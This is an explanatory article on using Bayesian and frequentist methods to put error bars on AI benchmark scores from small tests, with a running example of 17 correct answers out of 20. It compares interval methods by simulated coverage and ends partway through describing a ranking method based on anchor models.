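# Bayesian hypothesis testing of AI capabilities from small samples

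## What a test score says about a model's true success rate

Bayesian hypothesis testing of AI capabilities is a way of judging what an AI model can do from a limited number of test results. An evaluator gives the model a benchmark, which is a set of questions or longer tasks such as repairing a faulty program, and marks each attempt right or wrong. The model's score is the share it gets right. Evaluators use scores to compare models with one another or with people, and to judge whether a model has a skill that could do harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks. In each case they want to know how the model would do on questions beyond those in the test. A Bayesian analyst treats this as an unknown success rate, θ (the Greek letter theta), and uses the results to work out how probable each possible value of θ is. The analyst can then calculate the probability of a hypothesis such as "this model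 gets more than 70% of such questions right".

Most published scores come without any statement of their uncertainty. This matters less on a benchmark of several thousand questions, where chance largely averages out, than on one with a few dozen, where it does not. In the example used throughout this section, a model answers 17 of 20 questions correctly, a score of 85%, and the evaluator wants to know whether its true success rate is above 70%, the known rate of an earlier model.

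### Two sources of chance

If the evaluator had picked a different 20 questions, the model might have got 15 or 19 right. The score might also have changed on a second attempt at the same 20, because language models generate text partly at random and can solve a problem once and fail it the next time.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, puts both kinds of luck into one formula. The starting point is to regard the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar ones. The mark on question i is then

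s_i = x_i + ε_i

where x_i is the model's success rate on that particular question and ε_i is the luck of the run (one attempt at the question), which averages out to zero. The overall success rate θ is the average of x across the whole population. For a test of n questions, each tried once, the variance of the score, which is the square of its standard deviation, splits in two:

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

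Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. E[σ²] is the variance between runs on the same question, averaged over questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first data noise and the second prediction noise.

Data noise remains even when a model gives the same answer every time. Wang gives the example of a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. The number right varies from one set of 100 questions to another with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so a lead of two is very weak evidence that B is better.

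With right-or-wrong marks and one run per question, the two parts of the variance always add up to θ(1 − θ), however the total divides between them. For example, a steady model might always solve 85% of the questions in the population and never solve the rest, while an erratic model has an 85% chance on every question. On fresh sets of 20 questions, both models' scores would vary with the same standard deviation, about 8 percentage points, so a single result of 17 out of 20 fits both equally well. On a second run of the same 20 questions, the steady model's score would not change, while the erratic model's would still vary with a standard deviation of about 8 points.

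Repeated runs can separate prediction noise from data noise and reduce the former. If the model tries each question K times and the evaluator averages the scores, prediction noise shrinks to E[σ²]/K while data noise, Var(x), stays the same. Miller gives the example of a test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Compared with a single run, two runs per question remove a third of the variance and four remove half. More runs can never remove more than two thirds, so any further reduction has to come from adding questions.

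Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured prediction noise for AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools. They tested three openly available models in twelve configurations, running each configuration ten times on all 500 software repairs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. Runs still differed when the temperature (the control for randomness in word choice) was set to zero, because small differences in how the hardware carries out the arithmetic can lead an agent to take different steps. One agent averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The θ(1 − θ) formula gives a total standard deviation of 2.1 points for 500 questions. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 1.5 points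 from the choice of questions, so the two sources mattered about equally, at least for this agent.

Whether data noise matters depends on which kind of accuracy the evaluator wants to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, meaning performance across the wider universe of similar questions. An evaluator who cares only about the exact 20 questions on the test can ignore data noise. Most people who quote a score are interested in generalized accuracy, which is also what θ means in the running example.

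The formulas above assume that the questions were drawn at random, but most benchmark questions are not. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 17.1% had used random sampling for any of their questions, while 27.0% had chosen at least some because they were easy to get. If the 20 questions are unrepresentative, neither these formulas nor Bayes' rule will reveal it.

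### Why small tests persist

More questions would reduce both kinds of noise. Evaluators can have thousands of questions on school-level material, but expert-level questions are harder to get. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a set of 510 legal contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. More than 60 expert mathematicians worked on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, which has about 300 problems in 23 categories. Some of those categories have fewer than three problems.

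Long agent tasks are even scarcer. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, rates each model by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the suite held 228 tasks in January 2026. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those 31; the other times were estimates. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. For its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and attributes the width to the shortage of very long tasks and to the best models having nearly exhausted the suite. METR has since added much longer tasks, according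 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe the capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

Grading can also be the bottleneck. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye tested models on regular jobs at their research group, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They held the results to the standards they expect of human colleagues, and found this more work than running most standard benchmarks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to choose numbers of questions and runs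 that balance statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference) against budget.

### How developers report scores

Developers usually report single-run accuracy, the percentage of questions a model gets right when it tries each one once. Bjarnason and colleagues describe this as standard practice in research papers, model releases and public leaderboards. A score of 85% doesn't show whether the test had 20 questions or 20,000, or how much the result might change if the model took it again. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, an agent earned 19 of 28 points on a task in one run and none in another.

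A more careful format adds the standard error, an estimate of how far the score would typically stray from θ if the evaluator repeated the whole test with new questions. For right-or-wrong marks it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed score. Miller recommends printing it in parentheses by the mean, along with the number of questions. For 17 out of 20 the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 20), or 0.08, and the entry would read "85% (8%), 20 questions". Readers can then form a 95% confidence interval by going 1.96 standard errors up and down from the score.

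Here the formula gives 69% to 101%, but no model can get more than 100% of questions right. The number 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results follows that curve closely, but 20 results are not many, and the real distribution is lopsided when the success rate is near 100%. A condition given by Bowyer and colleagues implies that on a 20-question test the upper limit exceeds 100% whenever the model gets 17, 18 or 19 right. If the model gets all 20 right, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty remains. Bowyer and colleagues show both faults on a real 20-question test of tool use.

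Developers of coding models and agents often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs at a question succeeds. To estimate it, the evaluator makes m runs at each question, counts the successes c, and averages this quantity over the questions:

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With 3 successes in 10 runs, pass@1 is 30% and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k runs succeed. For the same question, pass^2 is 3/45, or about 7%. The two measures can differ widely on whole benchmarks too. The agent that averaged 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. These figures describe how much a user gains from retrying or loses by needing the agent to succeed every time. Both are estimates,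 so a pass@5 from 20 questions needs an error bar as much as an ordinary score does.

Only 16.0% of the 445 benchmark articles reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The articles date from 2018 to 2024, so the share may have risen since. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) finds that almost none of the tools for small-scale evaluation quantify uncertainty.

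### From prior to posterior

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For a success rate it reads

p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) × p(θ) / p(data)

The vertical bar means "given". The prior, p(θ), is the probability the analyst assigns to each possible value of θ before seeing any results. The likelihood, p(data | θ), is the probability of these results if θ had a particular value. The posterior, p(θ | data), is the probability of each value of θ after seeing the results. Dividing by p(data), the probability of the results averaged over the prior, makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

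If the questions are independent draws, the likelihood of 17 right and 3 wrong is 1,140 × θ¹⁷ × (1 − θ)³, where 1,140 is the number of ways to place three wrong answers among twenty. The observed score is most probable at θ = 85%, but it is almost as probable at 80%, and even 70% is far from ruled out.

For the prior, statisticians usually turn to the Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Beta(a, b) has a height proportional to

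θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1)

Beta(1, 1) is flat: every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally probable. Larger values of a push the curve towards 100%, larger values of b push it towards 0%, and the curve narrows as their sum grows. The attraction of the family is that the likelihood has the same form as the prior. Multiplying the two only adds exponents, so a flat prior turns into

Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures)

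and 17 right with 3 wrong gives Beta(18, 4). No simulation or approximation comes into it. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this update for single models on small tests, and a few lines of ordinary statistical software will carry it out.

The mean of Beta(18, 4) is 18/22, or 82%, a little below the raw score of 85% because the flat prior pulls the estimate towards 50%. This pull weakens as the number of questions grows. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves a 95% credible interval from about 64% to 95%. The interval stays below 100% and extends further below the score than above it, as it should, since there is more room for error on that side.

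Non-Bayesian methods can give the same range. The Wilson score interval, a formula for proportions from 1927, also gives 64% to 95% for 17 out of 20. The impossible upper limit of 101% comes from the bell-curve shortcut, not from confidence intervals in general. The two kinds of interval have different meanings, however. A 95% credible interval contains θ with probability 95%, given the prior and the model of the data. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain θ in 95% of repeated tests, though each procedure's actual rate on small tests has to be measured.

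Both calculations assume that the questions are independent. Twenty questions about four reading passages carry less information than twenty unrelated ones, because a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of its questions. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. A Beta(18, 4) posterior from grouped questions would be too narrow for the same reason.

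### A p-value and a posterior probability

The evaluator wanted to know whether θ exceeds 70%. The probability that it does was 0.30 under the flat prior and is about 0.91 under Beta(18, 4), which is the area under the curve above 70%. The odds have moved from 7 to 3 against to more than 10 to 1 in favour. The Bayes factor for this pair of hypotheses is the ratio of the new odds to the old, about 25.

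The conventional method is a significance test, which assumes a null hypothesis, here that θ is 70%, and calculates how often a model with exactly that success rate would do at least as well as the one under test. For 20 questions, the probability of getting 17 right is 0.072, 18 right 0.028, 19 right 0.007 and all 20 right 0.001. These sum to a one-sided p-value of about 0.11. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so a researcher would report that the model is not significantly better than 70%.

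So the same 20 marks yield a 91% probability that the model beats the baseline and a verdict of "not significant". These are consistent because the p-value is the probability of results at least this good if θ = 70%, while the posterior gives the probability that θ is above 70% given the results. Reading the p-value of 0.11 as the probability that the model is no better than 70% confuses the two, like confusing the probability that a crow is black with the probability that a black bird is a crow.

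In this example, the mistake would change the number only slightly, which may be why it is so tempting. Under the flat prior, the posterior probability that θ is 70% or less is 0.09, close to the p-value of 0.11. This closeness depends on using a flat prior and asking a one-sided question.

With a fixed threshold, a small change in the evidence can change the verdict. With one more right answer, 18 out of 20, the p-value would fall to 0.035 and the result would become "significant", but the posterior probability would rise only from 0.91 to 0.97. A result that misses the threshold also doesn't show that the model is at or below the baseline. A model with a true success rate of 85% gets 18 or more out of 20 only about 40% of the time, so it would miss the threshold more often than not on a test this short. The advantage of the threshold is that it limits false positives without needing a prior.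 An evaluator who requires at least 18 out of 20 will wrongly declare a 70% model better than 70% in fewer than one test in twenty.

The posterior depends on the prior as well as the new test results. Suppose the evaluator had earlier seen the model get 5 of 8 similar questions right. The flat prior would then have become Beta(6, 4) before the new test. The 20 new answers would turn it into Beta(23, 7), and the probability that θ exceeds 70% would be 0.81 instead of 0.91. The p-value for the new test would still be 0.11. A non-Bayesian could pool all 28 questions and get a p-value of 0.22, so both methods can use earlier test results. But a hunch that models of this size rarely exceed 70% can enter only through the prior, so two evaluators with different hunches will get different probabilities from the same 17 right answers.

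## How reliable error bars are on small tests

A 95% error bar should contain the model's true success rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The actual percentage is called its coverage. Nobody can check coverage on a real benchmark, because the model's true rate is unknown. Statisticians instead choose a true rate, simulate many tests from it, compute an error bar for each, and count how many contain the chosen rate.

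Bowyer and colleagues did this for the kinds of small test common in AI evaluation. In each experiment they drew 100 true success rates from a prior and generated 200 datasets from each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 artificial tests. They then computed several kinds of interval from every dataset, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. Repeating the experiments with five random seeds changed the measured coverage by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

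Coverage is a frequentist criterion, and a 95% credible interval is not guaranteed to have 95% coverage. But an evaluator who relies on these intervals for many models will still want about 95% of them to contain the true value.

### One model and independent questions

In the simplest experiment, the true rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the questions were independent. The 95% bell-curve interval (the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) contained the true rate less than 95% of the time at every test size. Even with 100 questions, it did so only 92.5% of the time.

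The intervals fall short of 95% coverage because the standard error uses the observed score p in place of the unknown true rate θ, so it shrinks to zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. A model with a true rate of 99% answers every question on a 100-question test correctly 37% of the time. The interval then contains only the value 100% and misses the true rate. Coverage for this model therefore cannot exceed 63%, even though many evaluators would consider the test large. A tenth of the simulated models had true rates below 5% or above 95%. Coverage for those models, calculated directly, is roughly 75%, which accounts for most of the gap between 95% and 92.5%.

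On shorter tests, bell-curve intervals are also unreliable for true rates further from 0% and 100%. A model with a true rate of 85% gets 19 or 20 out of 20 about 18% of the time, and either score gives an interval entirely above 85%. For this model, the interval contains the true rate 82% of the time.

The bootstrap is a popular alternative that needs no formula. The analyst draws 20 marks at random from the 20 observed ones, allowing repeats, and computes the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples, and coverage was still too low. If a model gets every question right, every resample is perfect too, so the interval has zero width, as the bell-curve interval does.

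The Wilson interval avoids the collapse by working out the standard error from θ itself. It keeps every value of θ that satisfies

|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ) / n)

Solving this for θ gives the two ends of the interval. With z = 1.96 they are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 right out of 20, the result runs from 84% to 100% and no longer shrinks to a point.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, contains every θ that an exact test on the number of right answers would not reject. Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, but this guarantee makes it wider than the Wilson interval. For 17 right answers out of 20, Clopper–Pearson gives 62% to 97%, while Wilson gives 64% to 95%. The lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is the 2.5th percentile of Beta(17, 4), and the upper end is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(18, 3). The flat-prior posterior is Beta(18,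 4), so the lower end leaves out the extra success that the flat prior adds, and the upper end leaves out the extra failure.

In the simulations, Wilson intervals and credible intervals from the Beta update both stayed close to their nominal coverage at every sample size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or Bayesian intervals. For a single model on independent questions, the Bayesian method is no more reliable than Wilson's 1927 formula. In the example of the 85% model on 20 questions, both intervals contain the true accuracy 98% of the time.

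Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found the same pattern at fixed true rates from 50% to 95% and sample sizes from 10 to 250. At high true rates and fewer than 50 cases, the bell-curve interval's coverage often fell below 90% and sometimes to 60% or less. The Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Agresti–Coull intervals performed well. Agresti–Coull adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the data, then applies the bell-curve formula. This is similar to using a flat prior, which adds one of each.

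An interval with good coverage can still be wide. According to Anglin's figures for the Agresti–Coull interval, an evaluator who expects a success rate of 85% needs 51 questions for an interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points, 199 for 5 points, and 786 for 2.5 points.

### Questions that come in groups

For questions grouped by passage, Bowyer and colleagues use a small hierarchical model, in which each group t has its own success rate θ_t scattered around the overall rate θ:

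θ ~ Beta(1, 1), d ~ Gamma(1, 1)

θ_t ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

The sign ~ means "is drawn from", and Gamma(1, 1) is a distribution over positive numbers with a mean of 1. The groups' rates stay close to θ when d is large and move towards 0% or 100% when d is small, so with a small d the model gets most of a passage's questions right or most of them wrong.

No simple formula gives the posterior here, so the analyst approximates it by importance sampling:

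1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior.
2. For each pair, calculate the probability of the number of right answers seen in every group.
3. Draw again from the 10,000 pairs, with repeats, choosing each in proportion to that probability.
4. Cut off 2.5% of the resulting θ values at each end.

Bowyer and colleagues compared a Bayesian model of the groups with Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and bootstrap intervals, and with bell-curve intervals with and without Miller's correction for grouping. Only the Bayesian model had the right coverage at all test sizes. The corrected standard error has to estimate the correlation within groups from the same few answers, and it failed on small tests. The researchers wrote that they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data.

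Anglin has since tested one. It replaces the number of questions in Wilson's formula by an effective number:

n* = n / (1 + ρ(B − 1)) × (1.96 / t)²

Here B is the number of questions per group, and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. When there are few groups, t replaces 1.96. It comes from Student's t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one. Suppose the 20 questions in the running example cover four passages, with five questions on each, and ρ = 0.3. Then t is 3.18 and n* is about 3.4, so the 20 questions count for no more than three or four independent ones. The interval for a score of 85% widens from 64–95% to about 35–98%.

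Anglin's simulations estimated how often a model classified texts correctly when each person had written several of them. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the same adjustment to the Agresti–Coull interval gave coverage of 94.7%. But texts by the same person were only mildly correlated, with ρ around 0.1. In the model of Bowyer and colleagues, ρ equals 1/(1 + d), which averages about 0.6. Neither study compares the two methods on the same data, so it is unclear whether the adjusted interval would keep this coverage under the stronger correlation.

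Repeated runs of one question also form a group. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) examined tests of agents that operate software, in which evaluators typically run each configuration of a task three times. Bell-curve intervals for the success rate on one configuration contained the true rate only 25% of the time, because three successes or three failures give an interval of zero width. Wilson intervals contained it about 95% of the time, even with a single run. For the score on the whole suite, bootstrap intervals that resampled only the runs contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the configurations too raised this to 56%, and also resampling the broader scenarios they belong to raised it to 95%. The bootstrap can therefore work if it resamples at every level where results vary by chance.

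The right width for an interval also depends on whether the evaluator cares about these particular questions or about others like them. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites an analysis of code tests that pooled all the runs as if they were independent. The resulting interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

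Bowyer and colleagues could not see how best to build a non-Bayesian interval for pass@k. Ye constructs one for a fixed benchmark, with guaranteed coverage for any number of questions and runs. In 41 of 135 simulated settings, the usual bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely. When k is much larger than the number of runs, the data support only a lower bound, because a question the model has never solved may still have a small chance of success on each try, which a few failures can't rule out.

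### Comparing two models

Evaluators often want to know which of two models is better. If the models answered different questions, or only their totals are available, Bowyer and colleagues give each model its own flat prior and Beta posterior. To get the probability that model A beats model B, the analyst draws a value of θ from each posterior, notes which is larger, and repeats this K times:

P(θ_A > θ_B | data) ≈ (number of draws with θ_A > θ_B) / K

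Suppose A gets 17 out of 20 and B gets 14 out of 20 on a separate set. The posteriors are Beta(18, 4) and Beta(15, 7), and A scores higher in about 86% of draws. With 2,000 draws, the simulation error is less than one percentage point. The same draws give an interval for the difference that runs from about 11 points in B's favour to 38 points in A's. Because the interval includes zero, a reader who looked only at it would see that the test was inconclusive but might miss that the odds are about six to one in favour of A.

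On small tests, bell-curve intervals for the difference covered the true value far less often than intended. Replacing the multiplier 1.96 with values from the t distribution improved coverage but made the intervals more than 100 points wide at the smallest sizes. Newcombe's hybrid score interval, from 1998, is a better method, but Bowyer and colleagues note that it is harder to program and absent from standard libraries.

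They also looked at the odds ratio, which is A's odds of success divided by B's. The usual non-Bayesian interval for it comes from Fisher's exact test, which guarantees at least the stated coverage but can produce very wide intervals. With 10 questions per model, 17% of these intervals were infinitely wide, and with 3 questions, 43.5% were. The Bayesian intervals had excellent coverage at every test size, for both the difference and the odds ratio.

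Altham explained in 1969 that Fisher's test is cautious because it is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors, which favour one model as strongly as possible and disfavour the other. In the example, Fisher's one-sided p-value of 0.23 is exactly the posterior probability that A is no better than B when these priors favour B. With flat priors, that probability is 0.14.

If both models answer the same questions, the comparison can be more precise. Suppose A solved the 14 questions that B solved, and three more. Ignoring the pairing gives a standard error of 13 points for the difference. Calculating it from the question-by-question differences reduces it to 8 points, because hard questions that both models fail no longer add noise.

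The Bayesian model for comparing two AIs, A and B, on the same questions has three unknowns: their two success rates, which have flat priors, and the correlation ρ between their results. The prior for ρ favours positive values, since most questions that are hard for one AI are hard for another. The model assumes that each question produces a pair of hidden scores from a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation ρ, and that an AI answers correctly when its hidden score is above zero. The analyst needs only four counts from the test: the questions solved by both AIs, by A alone, by B alone, and by neither. The analyst then estimates the posterior by importance sampling with 10,000 draws.

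In this setting, every non-Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues tried on small tests contained the true value much less often than its nominal level. They recommend the paired Bayesian model, or the separate Beta posteriors as an easier substitute that gives wider intervals.

### Scores that are not averages

Some tests ask a model to find things, such as harmful messages in a large collection. Accuracy is then a poor measure, because a model that flags nothing is right about every harmless message. Evaluators often report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that deserve it) with recall (the share of deserving items that the model flags):

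F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the correct flags, FP the false alarms and FN the misses. The bell-curve formula for averages does not apply to this ratio.

The Bayesian model puts a flat prior, Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1), on the shares of the four possible outcomes: correct flags, false alarms, misses and items correctly left unflagged. This prior extends the flat Beta prior from two outcomes to four. Updating it adds each outcome's observed count to that outcome's parameter of 1. The analyst then draws sets of shares from the posterior and computes F1 for each set. For 8 correct flags, 1 false alarm, 2 misses and 9 items correctly left unflagged, F1 is 84%, with a 95% credible interval from about 56% to 93%.

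These intervals tracked their nominal coverage closely in the simulations of Bowyer and colleagues, while bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely. Anglin also found that, when a tenth of the items should have been flagged, ordinary bootstrap intervals from 30 to 100 items rarely reached even 90% coverage. Adding one imaginary item to each of the four outcomes before resampling raised coverage to about 95% in almost every case. The Dirichlet prior adds the same four imaginary items, so the corrected bootstrap is more similar to the Bayesian method than its name suggests.

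### When the true rates do not come from the prior

In their main simulations, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true success rates from the same prior they then used for inference, which favours the Bayesian intervals. Each interval holds 95% of the posterior probability, so across many draws from the prior, 95% of the intervals must contain the true value, apart from numerical error. These simulations are therefore stronger evidence that the bell curve and the bootstrap fail than that the Bayesian method works.

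Further simulations tested what happens when the prior is wrong. They kept the flat prior for inference but drew true rates from Beta(10, 10), which centres on 50%, and from two narrow distributions centred on 83% and 17%. The Bayesian intervals were too wide, but this problem faded fairly quickly with more questions. Other simulations fixed the true rate θ at 50%, 80% and 95%, with 3,000 datasets for each, and produced much the same pattern of results as before. Across these checks, Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the bell-curve intervals, and it was often better on small tests.

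When two models answered the same questions, the paired Bayesian and bell-curve intervals had similar coverage if the models were equally good. The Bayesian intervals were more robust if one model was much better than the other.

The checks for grouped questions are less thorough. The Bayesian model stayed close to ideal when they varied θ, but the simulations still drew d, which controls how much the groups differ, from the prior used for inference. An evaluator whose passages vary in some other way can be less sure that the error bars are reliable.

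Average coverage across many true rates can also hide poor coverage at a particular rate. On a ten-question test, a model with a true rate of 98% makes at least one mistake 18% of the time. With a flat prior, a single mistake gives the posterior Beta(10, 2), whose 95% interval ends at 97.7%, just below the true rate. The flat-prior interval therefore covers only 82% of the time for this model. Wilson's interval for the same result extends to 98.2%, so it includes the true rate.

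Arawjo measured such cases at twelve fixed success rates from 2% to 98%, simulating 2,000 tests for each combination of rate and test size. The Jeffreys prior in the table is Beta(½, ½), which puts more probability near 0% and 100% than the flat prior does.

| 95% interval | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18 points |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18 points |
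| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 21 points |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23 points |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 21 points |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20 points |

Seven of the twelve success rates are at most 10% or at least 90%, which makes this a harsh test. On samples from real benchmarks, where the full-benchmark score stood in for the true success rate, the Wilson interval contained that score 95.8% of the time and the flat-prior interval 95.9%. The choice between them matters mainly for models that almost always succeed or almost always fail. Those cases are common because developers test strong models on nearly solved benchmarks and test for dangerous skills that a model may barely have.

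### The frequentist reply

Arawjo's study, from September 2026, accompanies evalstats, a free software package that chooses a statistical method to suit the data. The package's defaults are mostly frequentist. Frequentist methods, such as confidence intervals, treat θ as fixed and are judged by how they perform over repeated tests. The recommendations are for tests of 15 to 100 questions, and the software reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15.

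Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for one model's right-or-wrong marks. The Jeffreys interval did slightly better on a measure that combines width with the size of any miss, but Arawjo chose Wilson to keep the methods consistently frequentist. For two models answering the same questions, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to the number of questions that only A solved and one to the number that only B solved, then applies a formula based on the normal distribution. If A alone solved three of 20 questions and B alone solved none, the interval runs from 5 points in B's favour to 33 points in A's.

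In the simulations, Bonett–Price intervals averaged 97.9% coverage, with a low of 91.7%. The paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues averaged 97.4%, with a low of 89.0%. The two performed about the same on real benchmark data. These results show that non-Bayesian methods can also handle paired comparisons on small tests. The original simulations suggested otherwise because they compared the Bayesian model with weak alternatives.

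Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian paired method deteriorates beyond about 125 questions, more than Bowyer and colleagues simulated. Even below that size, the Bayesian test for paired right-or-wrong marks sometimes found a difference between two equally good models too often. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives, it produced 2.1% with 20 questions, 6.4% with 75 and 9.4% with 100.

This is odd, because more data should make a Bayesian analysis more accurate. The likely cause is the importance sampling. As questions accumulate, the posterior narrows and fewer of the 10,000 draws from the prior land near it. By a rough calculation, at 100 questions only about a hundred draws have most of the weight, too few to estimate the outer 2.5% of a distribution well. If so, the fault is in the approximation, and more draws or a better sampling method would fix it. Users should still avoid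 the published code on larger tests.

Arawjo argues for staying frequentist because users find priors difficult to construct, some of the Bayesian intervals were wider than necessary, many Bayesian methods need heavy computation, and readers in several fields expect p-values and confidence intervals. The computation argument is weak for the models in this section, since the slowest calculation that Bowyer and colleagues timed took 200 milliseconds, far less time than running the test itself. The difficulty with priors is a stronger objection, although a flat prior for a single success rate is easy to construct.

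Arawjo concedes that posterior probabilities are closer to what people want from an interval, and calls a Bayesian version of the package an exciting direction. The package already uses a Bayesian interval by default for differences between ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5.

The two studies agree about the bootstrap, and Arawjo advises against it for tests of fewer than 100 questions. To compare eight prompts for a small model that sorted customer-support tickets, Arawjo repeatedly drew 20 tickets from a set of 120 and treated the results on all 120 as the truth. The prompt that scored highest on the 20 tickets was the wrong choice in 43% of draws. Even after a correction for comparing all 28 pairs of prompts, at least one bootstrap interval missed the true difference in about 90% of draws. With Bonett–Price intervals and the same correction, this happened in 0.6% of draws. But the Bonett–Price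 intervals were so wide that they ruled out the worst prompt only 3% of the time. With 80 tickets, they ruled it out 97% of the time.

All these methods assume that the answers were graded correctly. Many evaluators now use an AI model as the grader, and its errors can distort any interval, Bayesian or not, because adding questions doesn't remove a consistent bias. Arawjo shows this with 860 student essays on four topics, graded by a panel of six AI models. The panel agreed well with human graders on a sample, but its scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), while human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). To correct for this, evalstats uses human grades for a random sample, preferably at least 30 items per condition, to estimate the AI graders' bias and the uncertainty of that estimate. This correction raised the p-value for the essays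 to 0.31.

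## Ranking a new model against known models with Bayes' rule

For a single model, the methods described so far count right answers without regard to which questions the model solved. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Xiao, Su and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what this can miss. Models A and B take a two-question test. A solves only question X and B solves only question Y, so both score 50%. But 90% of models solve X, and only 20% solve Y. B solved the harder question but missed one that nearly every model solves, so it isn't obvious which model is better.

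Researchers at Tencent Hunyuan, the AI model group of the Chinese company Tencent, published a method for such cases in April 2025. It compares the new model with anchor models, which the evaluator has already run many times on the same questions. It then calculates the probabilities that the new model ranks below all the anchors, above them all, or between a particular pair. In the researchers' own tests, the method placed the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 between OpenAI's o3-mini-high and o1.

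### From anchor models to a posterior

Suppose there are N anchors, and anchor i solves question j in a share r_ij of its runs. Its overall success rate θ_i is the average of r_ij over all questions. The evaluator numbers the anchors from the lowest success rate, θ_1, to the highest, θ_N.

The new model has an unknown rate θ_x on the same questions. The anchors' rates divide the range from 0% to 100% into N + 1 intervals. Each competing hypothesis is that θ_x lies in a particular interval, and exactly one of them is true. Xiao and colleagues add two artificial anchors, one that fails every question (θ_0 = 0) and one that solves every question (θ_N+1 = 1), so that the outermost intervals also have an anchor at each end.

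The prior probability of an interval is proportional to its width:

P(interval i) = θ_i+1 − θ_i

This is the flat prior from the single-model case, divided into pieces. The researchers justify it by the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution that adds the least information to what is already known.

The next step is the likelihood. For a model in interval i, the probability of solving question j is taken to be the average of the two neighbouring anchors' rates:

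p_ij = (r_ij + r_i+1,j) / 2

The probability of a wrong answer is 1 − p_ij. The average is exact if θ_x is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval and the chance of solving the question rises linearly from one anchor's rate to the next.

Multiplying over the questions gives the probability of the whole set of answers:

P(answers | interval i) = (product of p_ij over the questions solved) × (product of 1 − p_ij over the questions failed)

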